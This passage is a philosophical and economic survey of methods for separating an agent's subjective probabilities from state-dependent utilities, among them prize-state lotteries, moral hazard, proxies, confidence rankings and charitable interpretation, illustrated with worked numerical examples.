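If an agent's beliefs make it hard to measure her desires, we could ask her to set those beliefs aside. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use both the agent's actual preferences and the preferences she would have if the states had probabilities chosen by the theorist.

This could work for the woman who might lose her job. She gave probability 0.6 to keeping it (A) and 0.4 to losing it (B), and winning the larger sum instead of the smaller one was worth 1 to her in A and 2 in B. Her bets depend on the probability times this gain, which is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. If we ask her to suppose that A and B are equally likely, the products become 0.5 and 1. Dividing each actual product by the supposed one cancels the gains and leaves 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Since the supposed probabilities were equal,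 her own must be in the ratio of 1.2 to 0.8, so they are 0.6 and 0.4.

This works if she adopts the supposed probabilities and leaves her desires unchanged. But Schmeidler and colleagues require only that her two sets of preferences be consistent, which doesn't guarantee that she has done so. Karni and Philippe Mongin, in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), point out that the system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, and so doesn't guarantee a unique probability for the agent.

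For example, another theorist might ask her to suppose that A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.2. If she did exactly this, the products would be 0.8 and 0.4, and the theorist would again find that her own probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4. But if her answers implied equal products, perhaps because imagining a secure job changes how she thinks about losing it, the same calculation would give A a probability of 0.75. In both cases she prefers more money to less in each state, so neither theorist would notice anything wrong.

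### Prize-state lotteries

We can avoid choosing an auxiliary probability if the agent also compares options that give the states different probabilities. A prize-state lottery is a hypothetical gamble, with stated odds, that determines both the prize and the state. One such lottery gives the woman a 20% chance of keeping her job and winning the larger sum, and an 80% chance of losing her job and winning the smaller one. Karni and David Schmeidler used these lotteries in a 1981 working paper, and Schervish and his colleagues proved a similar theorem in 1990. Baccelli sets out Karni and Schmeidler's version of the proof, which has three steps.

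In the first step, the agent ranks ordinary acts, except that the prize in each state may be a lottery over sums of money. If this ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, we can value an act by adding up one number for each state. Each number combines a probability with a utility, and we can't yet separate them. Suppose the woman is indifferent between two acts. One gives her the larger sum if she keeps her job, and the other gives her a 3/4 chance of it if she loses her job. Both give her the smaller sum otherwise. Then winning the larger sum counts three quarters as much if she keeps her job as it does if she loses it.

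In the second step, she ranks prize-state lotteries. Each lottery includes the odds of her keeping her job, so she doesn't have to rely on her own beliefs about them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then gives each combination of prize and state a utility, unique up to the choice of zero and unit. When we included how bad it is to lose a job, the two sums were worth 1 and 2 to her in A, and −8 and −6 in B. If we set the worst combination at 0 and the best at 1, losing her job and winning the larger sum has utility 0.2, and keeping it and winning the smaller sum has utility 0.9. We would find these numbers by adjusting the odds of a lottery between the best and worst combinations, as we did for Bangkok.

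In the third step, we compare the two rankings within each state. If she ranks lotteries over money the same way in both rankings, then the numbers from the first step and the utilities from the second can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant in each state. The multipliers, rescaled to sum to 1, are her probabilities. Winning the larger sum instead of the smaller one raises her utility by 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B, and raises the numbers from the first step by 3 in A and 4 in B. Dividing 3 by 0.1 and 4 by 0.2 gives multipliers of 30 and 20, so her probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

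In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), Karni and Schmeidler show that a representation of this kind exists if and only if both rankings satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and agree within each state.

We can also use the theorem to measure the shift *k*(s), which we couldn't learn from choices among Savage's acts. We can tell that the woman dreads losing her job, because she would rather keep it and win the smaller sum than lose it and win the larger one. The method doesn't require any prize to be worth the same in every state, so it also covers agents who break Savage's axioms, such as the woman who needed a taxi when she was stranded. Baccelli adds the case of a husband who would become an ascetic if his wife died, and would then prefer less money to more.

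The method helps only partly with a husband who is indifferent among acts that differ just in the prize he gets if his wife dies. Savage's theorem implied that he was certain she would live. If he cares which prize comes with her death when he ranks prize-state lotteries, his indifference among acts must mean that he thinks her death is impossible. If he doesn't care there either, his desires explain the indifference, but we still can't tell how likely he thinks her death is.

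The third step shares a weakness with the 1983 method. Agreement within each state doesn't show that the agent compares states in the same way in both exercises. Suppose money seems more useful to the woman when she imagines having lost her job for certain than when she bets. The theorem would still yield exactly one probability, but its value for B would be too low. We have to assume that the utilities she uses for the hypothetical lotteries also guide her actual choices.

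### Comparisons that are not choices

Prize-state lotteries avoid the impossible options that Savage's constant acts required, because each prize is paired with a state in which it can occur. But nobody could offer Aumann's husband a choice between "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed".

Baccelli explains how far such comparisons are from ordinary choices. If two lotteries both give the wife the chance of survival that her husband thinks she has, he can compare them as he would compare ordinary acts. If they give her some other chance, he can ask what he would choose if he believed in that chance. But if the two lotteries give her different chances from each other, there is no choice for him to imagine, because he always acts on one set of beliefs at a time. The method needs these last comparisons, because preferences that hold one supposed probability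 fixed aren't enough for a unique result.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, at least when the agent can't influence the events. For agents who satisfy Savage's axioms, this is because equivalent pairs agree about every choice among acts. Even the assumption that $50 is worth the same to the husband in both states goes beyond choices, because it means that he is indifferent between "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed".

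Even when an agent's choices break the axioms and so show that her utility is state-dependent, they may not reveal her probabilities. Baccelli describes an agent who faces four states, in which *x* dollars are worth *x*, −*x*, √*x* and −√*x* to her. She wants money in two of the states and wants to be rid of it in the other two, and her attitude to risk also varies. Theorists have weakened Savage's third and fourth postulates to allow for some variation, but she breaks the weaker versions too. Baccelli conjectures that her choices among acts could never reveal her probabilities, because her preferences in different states have too little in common.

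Economists usually require that all evidence about preferences come from choices, a rule they call revealed preference. Baccelli would rather relax this rule than give up on identifying beliefs. Economists need to identify beliefs for many purposes, such as checking whether two people started with the same probabilities.

A critic could ask why we don't then just ask the husband what he believes. Baccelli answers that ordinary choices still supply part of the data. The resulting probabilities therefore have to fit how the husband acts, while his own report of his beliefs might not.

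Some comparisons across states are real choices. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) consider a physician who can give a patient an experimental drug or the standard treatment. Her utility may be counterfactual, meaning it depends partly on what would have happened if she had decided otherwise. For example, she may think it is worse to cause a death by giving the drug than to fail to prevent one by withholding it. In their framework, the state is how a whole population would respond, including how many patients the drug would save and how many it would kill.

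If the physician ranks policies for only one population, many combinations of a utility function and a state fit her ranking. Koch and colleagues therefore have her rank pairs of a policy and a population, so she can compare one policy in one city with another policy in a second city. If her ranking of all these pairs satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it determines her utility function except for its zero and unit. Koch and colleagues point out that someone with the budget to act in only one city would have to make this kind of choice.

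But the complete ranking also includes policies that no physician could carry out, such as giving the drug to exactly those patients whom it would save. The result also depends on treating a whole population as the state. When Koch and colleagues instead take the state to be how an individual patient would respond to each treatment, even a complete set of comparisons determines the utility function only up to an added constant that can differ for each type of patient, which is the shift *k*(s) again. We therefore can't tell from the physician's choices of treatment how bad she thinks it is that some patients would die whatever she did.

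### Agents who can influence the state

Drèze, who published Aumann's letter, looked for a solution that used only choices. From 1961 onwards he studied agents who can influence which state occurs. For example, an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target can miss on purpose. Economists call such cases moral hazard, a term they also use for people who become careless once they have insurance.

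*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the example of a manager who bets on whether a colleague's employee will get a promotion. By recommending for or against the promotion, she can give it any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Suppose that each dollar is worth 1 to her. If a bet pays $100 when the employee gets the promotion, she will recommend him, and the bet is worth 75 to her. If the bet pays $100 when he doesn't get it, she will recommend against him, and that bet is also worth 75. An observer who never saw her recommendations would still notice that she valued both bets above a guaranteed $50.

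This makes it harder to reweight her probabilities. If the promotion had a fixed probability of 1/2, we could multiply that by 3/2, multiply the probability of no promotion by 1/2, and divide each state's utilities by the same factor. But the manager uses different probabilities for different bets, and the new utilities have to work for all of them. When she recommends the promotion, the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 would become 9/8 and 1/8, which sum to 5/4. When she recommends against it, 1/4 and 3/4 would both become 3/8, which sum to 3/4, so neither result is a probability function.

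In general, let *r*(s) be the number by which we multiply the probability of state s. For every probability function *p* that the agent can bring about, we need

sum over all states s of *p*(s) × *r*(s) = 1

The manager's two extremes give the equations 3/4 × *r*₁ + 1/4 × *r*₂ = 1 and 1/4 × *r*₁ + 3/4 × *r*₂ = 1. Their only solution is *r*₁ = *r*₂ = 1, which leaves her probabilities as they were. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli proves a general version of this result and credits its main idea to Drèze. The description is unique if the agent can bring about at least as many linearly independent probability functions as there are states. Functions are linearly independent if none of them is a sum of multiples of the others.

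Drèze and Aldo Rustichini took this condition to mean that the agent can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli shows that such influence isn't enough. For example, suppose a manager can argue for creating a new post. If the firm creates it, a coin toss will decide whether Dana or Eli gets it. There are three states, in which Dana gets the post, Eli gets it, or nobody does. The manager can influence the probability of all three, but Dana and Eli always have the same chance, *p*. We could instead say that Dana's chance is *p*/2 and Eli's is 3*p*/2, as long as we also double the value of every prize to the manager when Dana gets the post and multiply it by two thirds when Eli does. Their chances still sum to 2*p*, so this description fits however hard she argues.

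The method also assumes that every way of influencing events takes the same effort. Suppose a manager can give her employee's promotion any probability she likes, but the effort of making it certain lowers her utility by 20 units, and the effort of giving it a lower probability lowers her utility proportionately less. She can't influence a second event, which has probability 1/2. We offer her bets on each event, first with prizes worth 100 and 0, then with prizes worth 50 and 40.

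| Prizes | Bet on the promotion | Bet on the second event |
|---|---|---|
| 100 if she wins, 0 if she loses | 100 − 20 = 80 | 50 |
| 50 if she wins, 40 if she loses | 40 | 45 |

With the larger stakes, she prefers to bet on the promotion and makes sure that it happens. With the smaller ones, an extra 10 isn't worth an effort of 20, so she would do nothing and lose a bet on the promotion. She therefore prefers to bet on the second event. This breaks Savage's fourth postulate, just as the stranded woman's bets did, although the manager's money is worth the same in every state. An observer who saw only this pattern couldn't tell which explanation was right. Karni has a version of the method that allows for actions that take unequal effort, but the observer has to see what the agent does as well as how she bets.

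Baccelli also has a more philosophical objection. The method yields a set of probabilities, each depending on how the agent uses her influence. Someone who asks the manager for a forecast usually wants to know how likely the promotion is apart from her bets, and Baccelli sees no principled way to extract this from the set. Drèze accepted that his approach was useless for events that nobody can influence, such as the weather.

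### Utility that depends on the act

Drèze's argument also assumes that the worth of a prize may depend on the state, but not on the act that yielded it. Baccelli thinks theorists should state this assumption openly. Without it, we could choose one set of multipliers for the manager's bet on the promotion and another for her bet against it. Each equation would then have its own unknowns, and there would again be many solutions. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2018) treats act-dependence as a further dimension, besides state-dependence and the usual changes of scale, in which infinitely many more descriptions fit the same preferences. Baccelli says that Karni and Schmeidler's solution would also fail if a prize's worth could depend on the act.

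He doubts that act-dependent utility has any clear interpretation in these cases. But people sometimes care how they won a prize. A manager might enjoy $100 less if she won it by arguing against someone's promotion. Koch and colleagues allow the physician's utility to depend on both her decision and the patient's possible outcomes, and their theorem can still determine that utility because the decision is part of what she ranks. The manager ranks only bets, so her choices give no separate measure of how much she dislikes winning in a particular way.

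If we do rule out act-dependent utility, the argument about the manager also works for some agents who have no influence. It relies only on her evaluating different bets with different probabilities, and Baccelli points out that people may do this for other reasons. For example, suppose a farmer thinks the chance of drought is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, and judges each option by whichever probability in this range makes it look worst, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. She uses 0.1 for an option that pays more in a drought and 0.3 for one that pays less then. To reweight her probabilities, we would have to satisfy both 0.1 × *r*₁ + 0.9 × *r*₂ = 1 and 0.3 × *r*₁ + 0.7 × *r*₂ = 1, and again the only solution is *r*₁ = *r*₂ = 1.

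The farmer's choices therefore determine her range of probabilities, although she can't influence the weather. This refutes the view of Drèze and Rustichini that choices can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities only when the agent can influence the states. But this approach doesn't help with anyone who maximizes expected utility. The choices of a farmer who gave drought a probability of exactly 0.2 would yield only one equation, 0.2 × *r*₁ + 0.8 × *r*₂ = 1, which has many solutions. The range from 0.1 to 0.3 also may not measure only the first farmer's beliefs, because a more cautious farmer with better information might make the same choices. Baccelli claims only a partial solution.

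### Responses to information

An observer could also give the agent information and see how her choices change. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023) describes a method of this kind that Jay Lu published in 2019. The method uses data on how often the agent makes each choice when she has different sources of information.

Two equivalent probability functions can imply different frequencies for each forecast, even though both can change correctly when a forecast arrives. The investor who gave a good year a probability of 0.5 had a risk-neutral probability of 0.4, because an extra dollar was worth only 2/3 as much to her in a good year as in a bad one. Suppose she now consults a forecaster who is right nine times out of ten, whichever kind of year is coming. If a good year has probability 0.5, she should expect a favourable forecast 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time. If it has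 probability 0.4, she should expect one 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of the time.

An observer could use her bets to check these figures. After a favourable forecast, her probability of a good year is 0.9, but the probability inferred from her bets is 6/7. After an unfavourable one, her probability is 0.1, but the inferred probability is 2/29. If the two forecasts are equally common, the inferred probabilities average about 0.46. But someone who follows Bayes' rule must expect her probability after the forecast to equal, on average, her probability before it. The inferred probability before the forecast was 0.4, so the inferred probabilities can't be her real ones. Her real probabilities after the forecast average 0.5, which was her real probability before it.

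This method doesn't require the investor to influence the economy or make impossible comparisons. But the observer has to see many choices and assume that the forecasts arrive as often as the investor expects. If she were too optimistic about the economy, the frequency of favourable forecasts would reflect the economy instead of her beliefs.

### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, asks the agent to bet on something related to the event rather than the event itself. In his example, Guillain-Barré syndrome has paralysed a man, and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. If extra money were worth three times as much to her in that case, for instance, her bets on his recovery would suggest that his chance is (0.1 × 3)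 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%.

Now suppose he joins a trial of a new drug. He is equally likely to receive the drug or a placebo, and his wife knows this but not which one he received. She still gives him a 10% chance with the placebo. If she would give him a 70% chance with the drug, her probabilities are as follows.

| Treatment | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
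| Drug | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The treatment is what Tsakas calls a proxy. He assumes that once her husband's health is settled, the wife doesn't care which treatment he had. We can then ask her to bet on the treatment, first supposing that he recovers. One ticket pays $100 if he recovers and had the placebo. Another pays $100 if he recovers and a random draw with known odds succeeds. She will be indifferent between them when the draw's chance of success is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. Both tickets pay only if he recovers, so how much more she would value the money in that case doesn't affect her choice. Similar bets supposing that he stays paralysed will show that she then gives the placebo a probability of 0.45/0.6 = 0.75.

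These two answers and the even odds are enough to work out her original belief. Let *r* be her overall probability that he recovers, when she doesn't know which treatment he had. Then

0.125 × *r* + 0.75 × (1 − *r*) = 0.5

so *r* = 0.4. The probability that he had the placebo and recovers is 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 probability of the placebo gives 0.1, the 10% chance she gave him before the trial.

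The answers 0.125 and 0.75 are the same on every equivalent pair that reweights only his health. Such a pair multiplies both probabilities in the recovery column by one number and both in the paralysis column by another, and divides the utilities to match. Each answer is a probability divided by its column total, so the multiplier cancels out, but the row totals do change. For example, the pair on which money is worth the same to her in both states triples the recovery column. After we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, recovery has a probability of 2/3 and the placebo has a probability of 1/3. The wife knows that the placebo had a probability of 1/2, so we can reject this pair.

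The method therefore relies on her accepting the odds the researchers announced, a fact about her beliefs that doesn't come from her bets. A defender of the inseparability view could point out that her bets on health and treatment together still fit many equivalent pairs of beliefs and desires. Tsakas chooses among these pairs by assuming that she accepts the odds and doesn't care about the treatment in itself. If she would feel guilty about having agreed to an experimental drug, the value of money to her might depend on the treatment, and her bets would no longer reveal the conditional probabilities.

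But both assumptions are easier to defend than the claim that money is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, which also lets researchers replace an awkward assumption with one they can justify more easily. Researchers can choose the proxy to suit the case, but it must be related to the event. If the drug had no effect, both conditional probabilities would be 0.5, and the equation would hold for any value of *r*.

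We can also usually find a proxy without running a trial. Tsakas suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, but that there is an even chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are random. She would ignore a charlatan's prediction, so her belief in that case is again the one we want to know. Unlike Drèze's approach, this also works for events that have already happened. The calculations assume that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas thinks we could correct for other ways of updating if we had separate data on how she does it.

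Once we know that she gives her husband a 10% chance of recovery, her ordinary bets show that money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered. Tsakas also derives a preference between the states themselves: she would rather he recovered than stayed paralysed. Her bets can't establish this without a further assumption, because they don't reveal the shift *k*(s), with or without the proxy. A woman with the same beliefs, who would also value money three times as much if her husband recovered, would place the same bets even if she hoped he would stay paralysed.

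## The view that belief is a mental state in its own right

Tsakas could work out the wife's belief about her husband's recovery because he already knew another of her beliefs, that her husband was as likely to have had the drug as the placebo. Realists about belief have no objection to using one belief to identify another. They think a person's confidence that it will rain is a state of her mind that helps to cause her preferences, much as a fever causes a high reading on a thermometer. Her preferences are evidence of her confidence but don't constitute it. If two pairs of beliefs and desires fit all her preferences, a realist concludes that preferences alone can't show which pair she has and that we should look for another kind of evidence.

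### Adding a ranking of confidence

One way to measure belief without bets is to start from comparisons of likelihood. The statistician Morris DeGroot did this in *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970). He left the relation "at least as likely as" undefined and stated axioms for it. He also assumed, in effect, that we can compare any event with the result of an ideal spinner, whose pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere on its dial. If someone thinks rain is exactly as likely as the pointer stopping in the first 60% of the dial, her probability for rain is 0.6. The comparison involves no prize, so it doesn't matter how much money would be worth to her in the rain.

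This would settle several of the earlier cases. If the agent with the dollar and yen tickets thinks the three exchange rates are equally likely, then dollars have constant worth for her and yen don't. If the husband in Aumann's example is as confident that his wife will live as he is that a coin will land heads, his bets show how much less he would care about money without her.

Joyce makes the same kind of addition to Jeffrey's theory. His agent has both a preference ranking and a confidence ranking, which places one proposition above another if she is more confident that it is true. The confidence ranking has its own axioms, most of which come from de Finetti. For example, if she thinks Ben is more likely than Ann to phone next, she must also think "Ben or Cleo" is more likely than "Ann or Cleo". The mathematician Villegas proved in 1964 that exactly one probability function fits a confidence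 ranking if the ranking is complete, satisfies these axioms and a continuity condition, and covers a domain with no smallest propositions.

A single comparison can rule out a large part of the family of equivalent pairs. In the weather example, the probability of rain was 0.6 × (1 − *c*), and *c* could be anything between −2/3 and 1. If the agent is more confident of rain than of dry weather, the probability of rain must be above 0.5, so *c* must be less than 1/6, which removes half of its range.

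We learn more from an exact tie. Suppose the spinner's result is neither good nor bad news to her, so that "the pointer stops in the first 60% of the dial" has the same probability, 0.6, in every equivalent pair. If she is as confident of rain as of this result, then 0.6 × (1 − *c*) = 0.6, so *c* must be 0. Since *c* is the only number left open, one tie settles the probability of every proposition she ranks. The only ties that don't help are between propositions with the same product of probability and desirability, because changing *c* shifts both probabilities by the same amount. In Savage's theory one tie would not be enough, because we can choose the probability of each state separately.

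Few people have a complete confidence ranking. Joyce (1999) treats completeness as an ideal in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, and an actual ranking meets it if the agent could extend the ranking to a complete one without breaking the other axioms. A realist can therefore accept that someone's beliefs are imprecise. If the agent's only opinion about the weather is that rain is likelier than not, her probability for rain could be anything above 0.5, and no further measurement would make it more exact.

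### Beliefs without strong desires

Joyce links the two rankings with a condition he calls coherence. If every pair that fits the agent's preferences makes X more likely than Y, her confidence ranking must place X above Y. The condition doesn't restrict her beliefs about propositions that her preferences leave uncompared. Joyce proves that when her desires are bounded, she can satisfy this condition and all the axioms for preference and still hold beliefs that no probability function fits. He concludes that the laws of probability are a requirement on belief that we can't derive from requirements on desire.

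Someone who thinks preferences determine beliefs could avoid this result by denying that a rational agent has any beliefs beyond those her preferences determine. Joyce objects that her beliefs would then depend on how strongly she felt about things. In the weather example, the agent's preferences determined that rain was more likely than dry weather only when we widened the range of desirabilities. On the view Joyce rejects, she would have to care more about some possible outcomes to form an opinion about whether it would rain. His example is a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire but can still think that some events are unlikely. According to Jeffrey, the philosopher Isaac Levi was the first to make this kind of objection.

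Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek give a similar example of a Zen monk in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They argue that none of the usual attempts to define degrees of belief succeeds, and that we should treat the concept as primitive. Someone who defines beliefs by preferences could reply that the monk's beliefs consist in what he would prefer if he had desires. But those hypothetical preferences would also fit many pairs of beliefs and desires, and giving him desires might change what he believes.

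Joyce also denies that theories with unique probabilities do better than Jeffrey's. He complains that they require prizes or acts that could make up for any difference between events. For example, Fishburn's theory requires an act that the agent would prefer performing on the condition that an asteroid destroys all life in the next five minutes to performing on the condition that there is peace and prosperity for a thousand years. It is hard to think of one. Joyce would rather ask the agent which event is more likely than assume that she has preferences about such an act.

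### Attitudes to conditionals

Bradley extends Jeffrey's theory without adding a separate ranking of confidence. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats the non-uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory as a formal version of a general problem, that people's behaviour doesn't determine which beliefs and desires we should attribute to them. It looks for a solution in their attitudes to conditional information. In the theory of Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, the agent ranks conditionals, such as "if it rains, the concert will be indoors", together with ordinary propositions. When the tautology has desirability 0, the rule for a conditional is

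des(if A, then B) = P(A) × [des(A and B) − des(A)]

The bracket measures how much better A would be if B were also true. We multiply this by the probability of A because the conditional makes no difference to the agent if A is false.

For example, suppose that rain has a desirability of 0 if the concert is indoors and −2 if it isn't. The agent thinks these cases are equally likely, so rain still has an average desirability of −1. The probability of rain is 0.6, so the conditional has a desirability of 0.6 × [0 − (−1)] = 0.6. Suppose the news that a friend is coming to visit is equally desirable to her, at 0.6.

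We can now test an equivalent pair from Jeffrey's theory, with *c* = 0.25 and *a* = 1. Rain has a probability of 0.45 and a desirability of −4/3, while rain with an indoor concert is still worth 0. Bradley's rule gives the conditional a value of 0.45 × 4/3 = 0.6, as before, but the visit is now worth only 0.6/1.15, or about 0.52. On this pair she should prefer the conditional to the visit, but she is indifferent between them, so we can reject the pair. Bradley proves that a rich enough ranking of conditionals leaves only one probability function, and a desirability function that is unique up to its zero and unit.

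Bradley's rule doesn't require a prize to be worth the same in every state, because it uses the desirability of A and B together. It also treats a conditional as a contradiction if its two parts can't both be true, so the agent doesn't have to rank a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg.

The drawback is a less familiar logic. Bradley accepts Adams' Thesis, which says that a rational person's confidence in "if A, then B" equals her probability for B given A. David Lewis and others proved that the thesis can't be true in general if conditionals are ordinary propositions with ordinary probabilities. Bradley thinks evidence about how people reason supports the thesis, so he drops the assumption that conditionals follow the same logic as other propositions.

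Bradley still infers beliefs from preferences, so his theorem doesn't show that belief is a separate mental state, though it does give realists a more sensitive way to measure belief. But this measurement depends on the rule for conditionals, and Bradley says that part of this rule reflects a choice of format more than a requirement of rationality. Under a different rule, the conditional might have a value of 0.52 on the second pair, and that pair would then fit the agent's ranking after all.

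### Zynda's challenge

The same problem arises for the expected-utility rule. In 2000 Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argued that even an agent who satisfies the axioms need not have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. He took an agent's probability function *p* and replaced it with

bel = 9*p* + 1

This runs from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. If rain has a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, their new values are 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, although "rain or dry weather" has a value of only 10, so bel is not a probability function. We would also get the wrong preferences if we put it into the usual formula for expected utility. But we can change the formula to match, by subtracting the prize's utility once for each event:

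sum over all events E of [bel(E) × *u*(prize) − *u*(prize)]

Suppose an act yields a prize worth 2 if it rains and a prize worth 1 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The new formula gives (6.4 × 2 − 2) + (4.6 × 1 − 1) = 14.4. It gives every act a value nine times its expected utility, so the ranking of acts doesn't change.

A theorem that gives an agent a unique probability function therefore does so only relative to a rule for combining belief and value. This is true of Savage's theorem even if we grant that his prizes are worth the same in every state. If we define the agent's degrees of belief as whatever numbers reproduce her preferences, we need a further reason to choose *p* with the usual rule over bel with the new rule.

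Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, attack this kind of definition more generally. Theorists have used representation theorems to define degrees of belief and utilities, and to justify the rules that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and that we should maximize expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can do neither. Real people break the axioms, so the definition doesn't describe their beliefs accurately. We could instead use it to introduce a technical quantity, but then we would need to explain why that quantity matters to anyone who wants to know what a person believes.

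*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* reverses the usual order by beginning with probabilities and utilities. It then tries to justify preferences based on expected value, starting from the principle of dominance, which says roughly that we should prefer an act that does better however things turn out. On this approach, a preference ranking that fits several pairs of probabilities and utilities isn't a problem for the theory's foundations, because the ranking doesn't define belief.

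### When two functions represent the same beliefs

Zynda's example seems to threaten realists too, since they have to say whether bel describes different beliefs from *p* or the same beliefs in other numbers. Hájek gave what he called a "flat-footed" reply in 2008, that a rational person's degrees of belief are supposed to obey the laws of probability, and bel doesn't. Elliott objects, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, that degrees of belief are not numbers. We can represent them with a probability function without ruling out other representations, just as we can measure a length in more than one way.

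We don't even need a scale on which lengths add. Rods of 2 and 3 metres make a rod of 5 metres when we lay them end to end. If we replace each length *x* with 10 to the power *x*, the rods measure 100 and 1,000, and we have to multiply to get their combined measurement, 100,000. We would also have to rewrite any physical law that involves length, but the rods would be the same. Elliott thinks switching to Zynda's bel is the same kind of change. Bel expresses the same beliefs in another format, and the new rule for combining belief and value is the old rule rewritten for that format.

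He proposes a test for when a new description expresses the same psychology.

- There must be one fixed conversion from old belief numbers to new ones, and one from old utilities to new ones.
- Beliefs and utilities must remain independent, so that any admissible belief function can go with any admissible utility function.
- The converted functions must always yield the same preferences as the originals.

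Zynda's example passes, because 9*p* + 1 converts every probability in the same way and leaves utilities unchanged. The state-dependent pairs from Savage's theory fail. On one description of the woman who might lose her job, winning the smaller sum was worth 1 in both states. On the other, it was worth 1 if she kept her job and 2 if she lost it, counting only what the money added to her life. No fixed conversion can turn a utility of 1 into both 1 and 2.

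Elliott applies his test to Savage's acts, but the test also separates the equivalent pairs in Jeffrey's theory. In Demski's example of the two paths, all four combinations of path and world were equally likely under the first pair but not under the second. A combination's new probability depends on both its old probability and its old desirability, so converting one probability function into the other requires using the agent's desires.

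A realist can therefore dismiss 9*p* + 1 as a change of notation and still hold that the two paths example describes two different minds. Zynda was more cautious. As Elliott explains, he held that at most the properties shared by all the functions that could produce the agent's preferences were real, which seemed to leave only the order of her confidence. Elliott replies that equivalent functions needn't share every meaningful property. For example, adding lengths is meaningful on the metre scale even though the other scale uses multiplication.

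We can't use the test to determine which of the two minds the traveller has. It also assumes that beliefs and desires are independent causes of preferences, which a defender of the inseparability view rejects. Anyone who treats probabilities as a way of describing preferences can still count both pairs as descriptions of the same thing. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* makes the related point about the usual theorems that even a unique probability function for an agent's preferences may fail to measure her confidence.

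### Interpretation and charity

Interpretivists think that what a person believes and wants depends on the best overall interpretation of her. They use general principles about what people are like to choose between pairs of beliefs and desires. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs and desires. Under Lewis's principle of charity, we should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that someone with his life and evidence ought to have. Elliott (2021) thinks Lewis's approach is basically right. Donald Davidson used Jeffrey's theory for a similar purpose. He began with a speaker's preferences about which sentences are true and, assuming that her beliefs were mostly true and consistent, tried to work out what she believed, what she wanted and what her words meant.

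Charity rules out some pairs easily. If a woman treats a die as fair, we could also describe her as almost certain that it will land on six but caring very little about what she wins if it does. If she has examined the die and seen it rolled many times, she has no reason for this belief and probably no reason for this desire. Requiring her beliefs to change with evidence would not exclude this description, because both probability functions meet that requirement. The principle has to constrain her initial probabilities, or how confident she should be given all her evidence.

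Charity helps less with the traveller who might pass her exam, because both accounts of her describe ordinary states of mind. If we learn that she has passed only three of eight practice papers, charity favours the account on which she expects to fail. Without such evidence, it may leave the choice open.

It isn't clear whether we discover Eve's beliefs or stipulate them when we interpret her charitably. Suppose that her journal rejects a third of papers, asks for revisions to a third and accepts a third, and that Eve knows this. The most charitable pair of beliefs and desires is the one on which she gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. But Eve may be an optimist who gives acceptance a probability of 1/2, and a pair with that belief fits her preferences just as well. If she is an optimist, and there is an independent fact about how confident she is, then the charitable interpretation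 makes her out to be more reasonable than she is. Charity is a reliable way to discover people's beliefs only to the extent that those beliefs follow their evidence.

Lewis thought that principles like charity were part of our concept of belief, not only a method for discovering what someone believes. On his view, to have a belief is, roughly, to be in a state that fits these principles best. Choosing the first pair is then not arbitrary, and there may be no further fact about Eve's beliefs that the choice could get wrong. But Lewis also required an interpretation to fit the rest of the person's life, and if Eve made confident forecasts about her earlier papers, those could outweigh charity. When the principles conflict and there is no settled way to weigh them, interpretivism leaves her beliefs indeterminate, though usually within a much smaller range than her preferences alone do.

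### What realists still have to explain

Realists often rely on what people say about their confidence. But saying "I'm 90% sure" is itself an act, and people have motives for it. A doctor may want to reassure a patient, and a forecaster may stay close to the consensus to avoid being wrong alone. Paying people for accurate forecasts would bring back the original problem. Suppose we ask Aumann's husband how likely his wife is to survive, and reduce a small payment by the square of his error. If he thinks she has an even chance, and money is worth a tenth as much to him if she dies, his best report is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91, the same figure that Savage's method gave.

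Realists can reply that this objection doesn't favour bets over reports, since bets are also acts with motives. They hold that a belief is distinct from any report of it, so they can treat reports, like bets, as fallible evidence. If the husband gives the same answer to a doctor, a friend and a stranger, and has different motives with each, the three answers together are better evidence than any one alone.

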